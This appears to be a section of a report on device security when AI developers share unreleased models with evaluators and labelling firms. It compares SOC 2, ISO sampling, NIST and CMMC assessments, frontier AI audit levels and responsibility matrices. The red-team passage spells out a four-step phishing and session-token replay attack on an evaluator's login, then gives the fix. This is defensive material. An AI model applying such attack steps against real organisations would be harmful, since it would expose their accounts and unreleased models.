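| Criterion | Subject | Examples for laptops |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Access to information | Inventory, disk encryption, protection of keys |
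| CC6.2 and CC6.3 | Users and their permissions | Removing access when somebody leaves |
| CC6.5 | Disposal | Erasing a laptop before selling it |
| CC6.6 | Threats from outside | Additional authentication for remote access |
| CC6.7 | Movement of information | Encrypted USB drives, protection of the laptop itself |
| CC6.8 | Malicious software | Malware protection, limits on installation |
| CC7.1 | Settings and vulnerabilities | Standard settings, regular scans |
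| CC7.2 | Unusual activity | EDR alerts and someone to investigate them |
| CC9.2 | Suppliers | Assessing the risk from a labelling firm |

The examples mostly come from the "points of focus", which describe important features of each criterion. Under CC6.7, AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) names laptops as mobile devices, whereas AC-19 leaves doubt about whether they count. However, a company can meet a criterion without following every point of focus, and the criteria set no deadline for updates.

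The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes additions that suit shared work well, including a full hardware inventory, a patching process, and getting equipment back from remote staff and partners who leave. Hicks and Dettloff point out in *Impact of AICPA SOC 2 updates* that the criteria themselves did not change and that companies could keep their existing controls, so Wolf & Company overstates the change by calling these additions new requirements. A recent SOC 2 report therefore doesn't guarantee that a supplier collects laptops from people who leave.

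### Type 1 and type 2 reports

In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose that on 1 March the evaluation firm requires laptops to receive security updates within 7 days and has software to enforce this. A type 1 report for that date could be entirely positive. In April the only administrator leaves, and updates stop until July. A type 2 report for the whole year should reveal the problem if the auditor tests laptops from those months. The developer should ask for a type 2 report from a supplier whose laptops can access an unreleased model, though a type 1 report is reasonable for a new supplier that has not yet operated its controls for long.

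A type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work. An auditor who finds that 2 of 25 laptops lacked malware protection may still give a favourable overall opinion, so customers who read only the opinion would not learn about those two laptops.

### Suppliers in a SOC 2 report

If the evaluation firm pays an outside IT company to manage its 20 laptops, that company is a subservice organisation in SOC 2 terms, meaning a supplier whose controls the firm needs to meet its own commitments. The firm's management chooses between two ways of reporting on the IT company, according to an appendix to Blanco-Best's written statement on *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022, available on the US Department of Labor's website).

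Under the **carve-out method**, the auditor does not examine the IT company's work. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the firm must still describe the services it buys and the controls it expects the IT company to have. The firm also describes how it monitors the IT company. In this example, the carve-out removes most of the laptop checks from the audit, including encryption, updates and EDR.

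Under the **inclusive method**, the report covers both companies. According to Linford & Co., the IT company has to make its own formal statement about its controls, sign a letter to the auditor and let the auditor test those controls. This gives the customer much better evidence, but the IT company has little reason to agree if it already has its own report. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* describes the method as uncommon.

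The firm cannot mark the criteria for laptops "not applicable" just because somebody else does the work. Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) explains that a company must describe how it meets such criteria through the third party. After a carve-out, the developer should therefore ask for the IT company's own report. Schellman, an audit firm, recommends checking it for a qualified opinion, exceptions, and duties that the supplier leaves to its customers. The developer has no contract with the IT company, so it will probably have to get the report through the evaluation firm.

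Those duties have a name of their own. **Complementary user entity controls** are measures that the audited company expects its customers to take, and Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* notes that both methods require the company to identify them. The evaluation firm might list three for the developer:

- Tell the firm within one working day when a developer employee should lose access to the test results.
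- Limit the evaluators' accounts to the version of the model they are testing.
- Block internet access from the test machines, unless both companies agree otherwise in writing.

The third duty resembles the one that Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood. The auditor's opinion assumes that customers carry out the duties on the list, so it can be correct even if the developer has never read them and the machines are open to the internet. When the report arrives, someone at the developer should assign each duty to a named person.

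The report may also omit a supplier. Labelling is not usually part of the daily running of a chatbot service, so an auditor examining that service might treat the labelling firm as an ordinary vendor under CC9.2. The auditor would then ask how the developer assesses its vendors, but would not examine the 400 laptops.

### What a sample can miss

ISO audit reports must carry a disclaimer that the auditor worked from a sample. How much this matters depends on the size of the sample and on how the auditor chose it.

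Suppose 4 per cent of the developer's 2,000 laptops, or 80, break its rules, and the auditor draws 25 at random. Each draw has a 96 per cent chance of producing a laptop that complies. To miss the problem entirely, the auditor has to draw such a laptop 25 times in a row, and the probability of that is 0.96^25, or about 36 per cent. In general, if a share p of devices is non-compliant, a random sample of n misses them all with a probability of about

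(1 − p)^n

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty laptop, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05, where p is the share of laptops that are faulty and n is the sample size. If 4 per cent are faulty, the auditor needs a sample of 74. The formula is slightly inexact because an auditor doesn't draw the same laptop twice, but with 2,000 laptops the difference is tiny.

| Non-compliant share | Number among 2,000 laptops | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
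|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 20 | 78 per cent | 299 |
| 4 per cent | 80 | 36 per cent | 74 |
| 10 per cent | 200 | 7 per cent | 29 |
| 20 per cent | 400 | 0.4 per cent | 14 |

A sample of 25 laptops will usually expose a control that has broadly failed, which is what the auditor mainly wants to know, but it can easily miss the few non-compliant laptops that an attacker needs. Even if all 25 pass, as many as 11 per cent of all the laptops, or about 226 machines, could plausibly be non-compliant. At that rate, all 25 would still pass in about one audit in 20.

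A random sample also gives every laptop the same chance of selection, whatever its user can access. If 50 of the 2,000 laptops belong to people who can download model weights, a sample of 25 has a 53 per cent chance of including none of those 50. The auditor should sample them separately or, preferably, check them all. Sampling makes little sense for the evaluation firm's 20 laptops. If one is faulty and the auditor checks five, the chance of missing it is 75 per cent, and checking all 20 would take perhaps a morning.

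With a management console, an auditor can examine the settings of every enrolled laptop at once, so sampling is more useful for testing the console itself. The auditor can pick laptops from the console and check that their real settings match the ones it shows, then pick people in the office and check that their laptops are listed in the console. The second test finds devices the company forgot to enrol.

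Sampling from an inventory cannot detect faults on devices that are missing from it. The labelling firm's 400 laptops are not in the developer's inventory, so an auditor would miss them even by checking all 2,000 machines listed there. Suppose 120 of those 400 laptops lack encryption, as do 80 of the developer's 2,000 machines. Across both groups, 200 of 2,400 devices, or 8.3 per cent, are unencrypted, but a perfect audit of the inventory would find 4 per cent.

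An auditor could avoid this by sampling from login records instead, because every labeller who opens the labelling page leaves an entry there, whoever owns the laptop. The auditor could pick 25 entries and ask the developer what it knows about each device. The developer would know nothing about many of them, which is itself a useful finding.

### What a published certificate tells an outsider

Company announcements usually describe certificates by product. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as covering the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The description does not mention model training, research or the storage of unreleased weights. The laptops of employees who run the listed services are probably in scope, but an outsider cannot tell whether researchers' laptops are. Other developers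 may define their scopes differently.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report is type 2 and covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, which includes the TanStack attack of May 2026. A customer with access to the report could check whether it records exceptions under CC6.8 or CC7.1, though the auditors may not have tested the settings involved. The period also ended more than five months ago. Suppliers often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", their own unaudited statement that nothing important has changed since.

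OpenAI limits the report to authenticated users of its portal. Outsiders have to make do with less detailed sources:

- **The certification body** must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, which standard and scope it covers, and the city and country, though it can limit this in exceptional cases, for instance for security reasons.
- **A SOC 3 report**, if the company has one, is for general use, according to AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*. It omits the detailed tests and results.
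- **Public registries** may contain questionnaires. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows a Level 1 entry, last updated in June 2025. Level 1 is a self-assessment made up of yes-or-no questions, so it records what the company says about itself.

These sources can show that a certificate exists and roughly what it covers. They generally omit exceptions, open minor findings, carve-outs and the customer's duties, all of which matter more for device security than the certificate does.

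The developer should ask the evaluation firm for its Statement of Applicability, latest audit report and list of open findings. It can make these documents a condition of the contract, which gives it more leverage over the firm than an outsider has over a large AI company. The request has to go to the firm because the certification body needs the firm's written consent to share its confidential information. HKAS's checklist calls for information about the auditor's samples in the report or related documents, so the developer can find out how many of the 20 laptops the auditor examined.

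## How NIST-based assessments and frontier AI audits check endpoints

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows a customer that the auditor was satisfied overall. NIST's assessment method produces a separate finding for each part of each control, so the customer can see where a company fell short. NIST describes the method in SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022), the companion to its control catalogue. A company can use the method to assess itself, and a customer can hire someone to assess a supplier with it.

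### The three methods in SP 800-53A

NIST breaks each control into short statements about the organisation. The assessor judges each statement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second finding also covers cases where the evidence was insufficient. There are three ways to gather evidence:

- **Examine:** read policies, settings, logs and other records, or watch people work.
- **Interview:** ask staff what they do and why.
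- **Test:** make a safeguard operate and compare the result with what should happen.

Suppose the evaluation firm's contract states that AC-19, access control for mobile devices, covers its 20 laptops. AC-19 contains four statements, and an assessor might find the following:

| Statement | Examine | Interview | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has set configuration requirements, including for use off-site | The policy requires encryption, EDR and updates within 7 days, at home as well as in the office | The administrator explains how the console applies the settings | Three laptops have the required settings | Satisfied |
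| The firm has set connection requirements | The policy requires an encrypted connection from outside the office | An evaluator describes how she connects from home | A laptop without the encrypted connection cannot reach the firm's files | Satisfied |
| The firm has written guidance on applying these requirements | The set-up guide is older than the EDR software | The administrator installs EDR from memory | A newly prepared laptop lacks EDR | Other than satisfied |
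| The firm authorises mobile devices before they connect | A list names the 20 approved laptops | The administrator says that no other laptop can connect | The assessor connects an unlisted laptop, and it gets in | Other than satisfied |

In the last row, only the test reveals the fault, because the list and the administrator's answer both look fine. But NIST lets organisations choose which methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them, so a supplier could truthfully report an "SP 800-53A assessment" in which nobody checked a laptop directly. The developer should ask which methods the assessor used for each device control.

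The first three statements concern the firm's rules, so the firm could satisfy them even if one of its 20 laptops was unencrypted. That fault belongs under CM-6, which requires an organisation to implement the settings it chooses. A developer that wants evidence about the laptops therefore also needs findings for CM-6.

An assessor visiting the developer would use AC-20 instead, because the laptops are external systems to the developer. The assessor would read the contract terms, ask who enforces them, and try to open the test page from a device that violates them. This would test the developer's gateway well, but it wouldn't require anyone to inspect any of the evaluation firm's laptops.

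### CMMC levels and the devices they cover

The US defence programme CMMC is the main case in which NIST's device requirements are tied to contracts and, as designed, checked by outsiders. A company that handles the government's protected information must reach the level its contract specifies before it can win the work. The programme has three levels, as the Department of Defense and SecurityWeek describe them:

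| Level | What the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171, Revision 2 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same information, where the most capable attackers are a concern | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years |

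The US Department of Defense expected 64 per cent of CMMC requirements in contracts to be at Level 1, according to Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*. At Level 2, assessors examine, interview and test, as they do under SP 800-53A. They work from a companion guide that splits the 110 requirements into 320 statements, and a company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every statement under it.

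How closely the assessor looks at a laptop depends on its category. If the evaluation firm took on defence work, its laptops might fall into the five Level 2 categories like this:

| Category | Example | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assets that handle the protected information | A laptop holding government test reports | Checks it against all the requirements |
| Security protection assets | The administrator's console for managing laptops | Checks it against the relevant requirements |
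| Contractor risk managed assets | A sales laptop that could open the reports, though company policy forbids it | Reads the security plan, with a limited check if something looks wrong |
| Specialised assets | A laptop the government has lent to the firm | Reads the security plan |
| Out-of-scope assets | A laptop that only displays a suitably restricted remote desktop | Nothing |

The third category is the weakest point for device security because it relies on a policy to keep the sales laptop away from the reports, and a policy can't stop malware. A developer that borrowed these categories for its own contracts would do better to leave this one out and require a technical barrier.

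### A score of 109 that fails

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points and deducts 1, 3 or 5 for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203. Only the requirements for multi-factor authentication and encryption allow partial credit. A company needs at least 88 points, or 80 per cent, for a conditional status, which gives it 180 days to meet the remaining requirements.

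The score alone doesn't decide the result, because only certain requirements can wait. Almost all of those worth 3 or 5 points must be in place from the start, as must a few worth only 1. Three invented firms show the effect:

| Firm | What is missing | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 one-point requirements, all of which can wait | 88 | Conditional status |
| Second | Timely correction of software flaws, worth 5 points | 105 | No status |
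| Third | Control over the use of external systems, worth 1 point | 109 | No status |

The third firm fails on SP 800-171's counterpart to AC-20, the control on the use of external systems. This requirement is a sensible priority for shared work, since a company that cannot control outsiders' devices may know little about where its information is. A developer that receives a supplier's score should also ask which requirements the supplier failed.

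A final status lasts three years, but a senior official must affirm every year that the company still complies, and the status lapses if nobody does. Morgan Lewis' *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain* (2026) links the CMMC rules to the False Claims Act, under which the US government can recover three times its loss from a false affirmation, plus penalties. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in 2021, under the scoring method that CMMC later adopted. A consultant told MORSECORP in 2022 that its real score was −142, but the company corrected the figure only in 2023, after a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025, according to the US Department of Justice.

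### CMMC after November 2026

Phase II was due to begin on 10 November 2026 and make outside assessment a widespread condition of Level 2 contracts. On 13 July, the Department of War (the Department of Defense's newer name) suspended Phase II and all later stages. According to its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the programme had imposed "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Self-assessments and selected government assessments continue.

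Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reported that Phase II would have affected roughly 80,000 companies, and that only 1 per cent of contractors in a 2025 survey felt fully prepared. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that there were also too few assessors. Over half of respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies also wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, which would suit laptops, because their settings can change the day after an assessment.

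In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who once held Davies's post, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors and so has a stake in their work, offered to help cut duplicate paperwork but defended the industry-led approach.

In October, a task force set out short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase II was still paused in early November, and the planned date seems to have passed without a restart. A supplier that advertises "CMMC Level 2" may therefore have assessed itself, so a developer should ask who did the assessment.

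### What RAND learned from other compliance regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares US schemes that make private organisations protect sensitive data or dangerous facilities. Before CMMC, defence contractors attested to their own compliance. Government auditors examined a sample of these contractors in 2019 and found missing multi-factor authentication and poor handling of known flaws. The department responded by moving towards outside assessment, a step it has now suspended.

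Mitch and colleagues found four things that a scheme needs: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and a means of enforcement. Several schemes lacked at least one of them for a time:

| Scheme | What it protects | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Health records | The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
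| FedRAMP | Cloud services for federal agencies | Approval took so long that some agencies used unapproved services |
| NERC standards | The electricity grid | Some companies did not follow the standards while they were voluntary |
| CFATS | Chemical facilities | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade |

The study also covered nuclear power plants and contractors that handle classified information. Their regulators can withdraw a licence or clearance, which gives companies that cannot operate without one a strong incentive to comply. Across the schemes, however, regulators seldom punished companies and usually gave them time to fix problems first.

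Mitch and colleagues could not tell which scheme protected best because public data on the security of the companies involved was too limited. Their study is therefore better evidence about what makes companies comply than about what keeps attackers out. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers.

For frontier AI, they offer four options and do not choose among them:

| Option | Who would take part | Main checks | Security | Burden on industry |
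|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections and government penetration tests | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Outside audits and regular scans | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Outside audits and regular scans | Medium to low | Low |
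| Self-regulation with government help | Any willing developer | None in common | Low | Low |

The ratings are the judgement of Mitch and colleagues. The right choice depends mainly on how dangerous one expects advanced AI to be. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, only the first option seems proportionate. None of the four options includes detailed security controls, so somebody would still have to write the rules for laptops.

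All four options are also aimed at developers. Yet one of the study's reasons for a common scheme is that a weak member can endanger everyone else, and this applies especially well to suppliers. PCI DSS covers shops and payment processors as well as banks, because a thief can steal card data from any of them. An AI scheme could similarly certify labelling firms and evaluators, so that they wouldn't need a separate assessment for each client. Small firms would need a lighter version, since many companies with fewer than 50 employees already call the defence rules a barrier.

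### The frontier AI auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of audit for the developers of the most capable AI systems. Independent auditors would see confidential information, verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover information security, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

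The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on the auditor's conclusions:

| Level | Duration | Access to the company | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Limited documents, written statements and some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Security documents, past incidents, and interviews across several departments | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more |
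| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, with inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

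The main advance over a product certificate is that auditors would examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer can protect its public product well while leaving its weights, training machines or internal code repositories exposed. An audit of the product alone would then be correct but misleading. It could also easily miss researchers' laptops, because they often aren't used to run the product.

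An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the developer's statements, so a claim that "all laptops run EDR" might go unchecked. At AAL-2, auditors would gather evidence themselves and should notice basic failures in the areas they examine. An AAL-3 auditor could ask for the management console, the registry of weights and every exception to the device policy.

Suppliers' devices are harder for auditors to inspect. The proposal's lists of what auditors should see at each level do not include them, and even at AAL-3 a developer cannot give an auditor access to machines it does not own. The auditor could read the labelling firm's contract and the records of its checks. The auditor would need the evaluation firm's consent to inspect its 20 laptops, and the developer should obtain that consent in advance through the contract.

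### Testing by attack

An attacker may get around a safeguard even after an assessor has found that it exists and works as intended. In red-teaming, hired attackers try to reach a goal, such as reading an unreleased model's answers, by any route the client permits. (AI companies also use the word for attempts to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.) Brundage and colleagues point out that penetration testers, who do similar work on a smaller scale, look for unexpected faults and combine several small weaknesses.

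Suppose all 20 of the evaluation firm's laptops have encryption, current updates and EDR. A red team might proceed as follows:

1. It emails an evaluator a link to a copy of the developer's login page.
2. The evaluator enters a password and a second proof of identity, which the fake page passes on to the real one.
3. The red team captures the evaluator's login token.
4. It uses the token to open the test page from its own computer.

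The laptops would have passed every check in the device policy. The fault is in the developer's gateway, which accepts the token from another machine. The developer can fix this by tying each session to a key in the laptop's hardware, and the red team can then repeat the attack to test the fix.

An attack also tests how quickly people respond. Even if EDR works and raises an alert at 10 a.m., staff might not read it until the next morning. An assessor would probably not discover this delay from the settings.

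A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a red team that fails in two weeks hasn't shown that the ten professionals described in the EU Code would fail in several months. The team can save time by starting with control of one laptop, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. But it needs only one way in and may ignore the rest of the firm's 20 laptops, so the firm still needs ordinary checks to find out whether all of them are encrypted.

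When several parties share the work, a red team needs permission from each party whose systems it attacks. The developer can authorise an attack on its own gateway, but the evaluation firm must agree to one on its laptops, and the cloud provider to one on its machines. Nobody should attack the labellers' personal laptops. The developer can instead give the red team a spare laptop and a labeller's account. The parties should also agree in writing which systems are off limits, and block access to them, to avoid repeating what happened in Irregular's tests.

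Many contracts will not require a penetration test unless the developer asks for one. NIST's penetration testing control, CA-8, is in the high baseline but not the moderate one. CMMC requires yearly penetration tests only at Level 3.

### Costs and confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates for frontier AI audits are rough guesses. They expect automation to reduce the price and suggest reserving the higher audit levels for cases where a mistake would do more harm. A leading developer can afford $1 million, but for a firm like the evaluator, that would be $50,000 per laptop. A small supplier would spend its money more sensibly on a device check by one assessor whom all its clients accept, followed by a short red-team exercise.

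Developers may also fear that auditors will leak their secrets, particularly if the same auditor works for their competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest several safeguards:

- Only a small part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises.
- Auditors work on monitored devices that the developer issues.
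- Contracts make auditors liable for leaks.
- The board receives the full report, and the public a shortened one.

These are reasonable answers for documents and interviews, but access to the models themselves is harder to protect. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

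A developer that monitors an auditor's laptop may learn what the auditor is about to examine, so the auditor needs the same limits on EDR as the evaluation firm.

Payment is also a problem, since an auditor who depends on a few large clients has a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. They propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if developers adopted the proposal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to want the non-profit "auditor of auditors" they suggest, whose standards would need government approval.

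## How responsibility for a shared device is divided on paper

When one company owns a laptop, a second manages it and a third owns the data it reaches, there should be a responsibility matrix, a table listing which organisation performs each security duty. An auditor who finds the laptop unpatched can then look up who was responsible for patching it. The matrix is usually based on NIST's categories of control.

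### Common, system-specific and hybrid controls

SP 800-53 distinguishes three ways of carrying out a control. A common control protects several systems at once, a system-specific control protects only one, and a hybrid control is partly common and partly system-specific. The invented developer might have one of each:

| Type | Example | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Common | PS-3, background checks | The personnel department, for every system |
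| System-specific | AC-3, rules on who can open which data on the labelling page | The team that runs the page |
| Hybrid | SI-2, updates on engineers' laptops | The IT department updates the operating system, and the research team updates its own programming tools |

A system inherits a control when the control protects it but another department or organisation develops, runs and assesses that control. For example, a developer's system on rented cloud computers inherits the locks and guards at the provider's data centre. Inheritance saves a lot of work because 50 systems can rely on one set of background checks, but if the personnel department forgets to check contractors, all 50 have the same gap.

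A system can inherit a control only to the extent that the control covers it. Suppose the developer's IT department runs EDR on all 2,000 managed laptops, and the security plan for the labelling page lists EDR as inherited. That is true for the few employees who use the page, but the 400 labellers use laptops without EDR. Someone reading the plan would think EDR covered everyone who uses the page.

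The word "hybrid" can also leave a gap, because it doesn't specify where one party's responsibility ends. For example, the IT department may think a browser extension on an engineer's laptop is a programming tool, while the research team thinks it comes with the browser, so neither updates it.

### The customer responsibility matrix in CMMC

Under CMMC, a company is expected to write down this boundary when an outside provider does part of the work. Suppose the evaluation firm takes on defence work and pays an IT company to manage its 20 laptops. The IT company never sees the government's reports, but it holds the laptops' logs and settings, which is enough to make it an "external service provider" under the CMMC rules.

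CMMC's scoping regulation requires the firm to document the arrangement in its security plan. The IT company's service description and customer responsibility matrix must show which company does what. The assessor examines the IT company's services as part of the firm's assessment. A cloud provider that handles the protected information must meet FedRAMP or equivalent requirements.

The matrix is most useful if it follows the short statements that assessors check. The requirement to correct software flaws in SP 800-171, Revision 2, has six: the company must set a time limit for finding flaws, one for reporting them and one for correcting them, and then meet all three. The two companies might divide them like this:

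| Activity | Who sets the time limit | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Evaluation firm | IT company |
| Reporting flaws | Evaluation firm | IT company |
| Correcting flaws | Evaluation firm | IT company, except for the evaluators' own test tools, which the firm updates |

A single row that lists flaw correction as "shared" would leave out the exception for the test tools. If the IT company finds and corrects every flaw but reports them late, the firm fails the whole requirement and gets no CMMC status. The IT company loses nothing unless its contract with the firm includes the same time limits.

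The firm can count an inherited statement as met only if it has evidence that the provider does the work for the devices in scope. The matrix records only a promise to do the work, so the assessor also needs the IT company's update records. The matrix resembles the list of complementary user entity controls in a SOC 2 report, but covers both sides' duties.

### The AI Controls Matrix and its roles

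The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has written a catalogue that divides controls among the companies behind an AI system. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix came out in June 2026. As Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, explains, it extends the organisation's older matrix for cloud services, so a company that already uses the older one does not have to start again. Of its 18 domains, only Model Security is entirely new:

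| Subject | Domains |
|---|---|
| Governance and staff | Audit and Assurance; Governance, Risk and Compliance; Human Resources |
| Software and models | Application and Interface Security; Change Control and Configuration Management; Model Security; Threat and Vulnerability Management |
| Data and access | Cryptography, Encryption and Key Management; Data Security and Privacy Lifecycle Management; Identity and Access Management |
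| Infrastructure | Business Continuity Management and Operational Resilience; Datacenter Security; Infrastructure Security; Interoperability and Portability |
| Monitoring and incidents | Logging and Monitoring; Security Incident Management, E-Discovery and Cloud Forensics |
| Suppliers and devices | Supply Chain Management, Transparency and Accountability; Universal Endpoint Management |

The matrix also indicates who typically owns each control. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* notes that the model provider owns some, the AI customer owns others, and the parties share the rest. These assignments are only starting points. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an auditor should confirm that the developer has marked every control as its own, inherited or the customer's. The developer should also review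 this division at least once a year.

Universal Endpoint Management, the domain for devices, has 14 controls. They cover policy, approved applications, compatibility, inventory, central management, screen locks, operating system changes, encryption, malware protection, firewalls, data loss prevention, locating a lost device, wiping it, and third parties' devices. A separate domain is an advantage because some AI schemes leave devices out. Bregkou notes that AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, leaves endpoint security to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2.

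Six of the 14 controls, including encryption, malware protection and remote wiping, apply only to "managed" devices, so they do not cover a labeller's personal laptop that nobody manages. The inventory control covers every endpoint used to store, access and process company data, which means the developer would have to list the 400 labellers' laptops as well as its own 2,000.

Control UEM-14, which covers third parties' devices, fits those laptops best. It calls for "technical and/or contractual measures", so a signed contract may be enough, as under AC-20(1). The guidance for every role except the cloud provider adds that, before outsiders' devices get access, they should meet the same baseline as the main parties' devices, with current patches, malware protection, a firewall and disk encryption. It sets no deadline for the patches.

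### One device control, five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guides for each role, some on putting the controls in place and others on auditing them. For UEM-14, they emphasise different things:

| Role | What it does | Advice on outsiders' devices |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | Put device rules in contracts, and lend managed laptops where possible |
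| Orchestrated service provider | Runs the services that connect models to applications | Ask suppliers to confirm every quarter that their devices were patched |
| Application provider | Builds applications for end users | Assess suppliers before giving them access, and limit what their devices can reach |
| AI customer | Uses AI services or applications | Let outsiders work through a secured web page or remote desktop |
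| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying computers | List the permitted types of device in the contract, with penalties for breaking the rules |

The invented developer is a model provider, and probably also an application provider if it offers a chatbot, so it should read both guides. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) include a sample clause for contractors stating that any device used to access the company's data will have full disk encryption and current antivirus software and "will not be shared with unauthorized individuals". That is a reasonable start, but a developer that used only this clause would do badly in an audit because, under the auditing guide for the same role, the agreement should also require continuous monitoring, prompt notice of incidents, secure disposal of models and data, and periodic audits.

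A developer could borrow ideas from the guides for other roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) give the example of requiring an active EDR agent on consultants' computers, which is stricter than the antivirus software in the sample clause. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) require auditors to determine how the company defines a third-party endpoint. Every developer should settle this definition, because a laptop it lends to an evaluator could reasonably count as its own device or a third party's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) also cover how to handle exceptions.

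The guides occasionally mix up the roles. In the model provider's auditing guide, the first check on handling incidents promptly is whether the *application* provider has a policy, and the checks on secure model formats focus on the orchestrated service provider. These are probably editing mistakes, but a developer that copied the guide into its own matrix could assign a duty to the wrong company.

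The guides give neither labelling firms nor outside evaluators a role of their own. The implementation guide for model providers treats data labelling firms and external AI researchers as outside collaborators, whom the developer binds by contract. Evaluators could be called AI customers because they use a model, but the guidance for that role is about organisations using AI in their own business, which has little to do with testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. Both kinds of firm can follow the general advice, but no guide specifies which duties are theirs.

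The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, comes a little closer. It describes eight types of participant, including data providers. A labelling firm fits this type fairly well, but the duties listed for data providers concern the quality, origin, privacy and classification of data, not the devices people use to produce it. The framework has no separate type for outside evaluators either.

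CoSAI says each activity in a responsibility matrix should have "exactly one accountable party". It argues that without assigned owners, companies spend the first part of an incident blaming each other.

### Twelve duties for one labeller's laptop

Suppose a labeller works from home on a personal laptop. The developer and the labelling firm signed a fairly typical contract before the developer adopted stricter clauses or an isolated browser. Its device terms start from the Cloud Security Alliance's sample clause:

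- The firm approves each device. It must have disk encryption, antivirus software and a current operating system, and the firm passes these rules on to the worker.
- The developer keeps the labelling page's access logs.
- Both companies remove accounts that are no longer needed.
- The firm reports security incidents to the developer. The page's terms of use tell workers to do the same.

In the table, an owner is the party that has to do the work. The firm remains answerable to the developer for duties it passes on to the worker, but this does not make it a second owner. The last column shows a clearer division that assumes the stricter clauses and the isolated browser.

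| Duty | Owner under the typical contract | Clearer division |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the device | Firm | Firm, after checking the settings |
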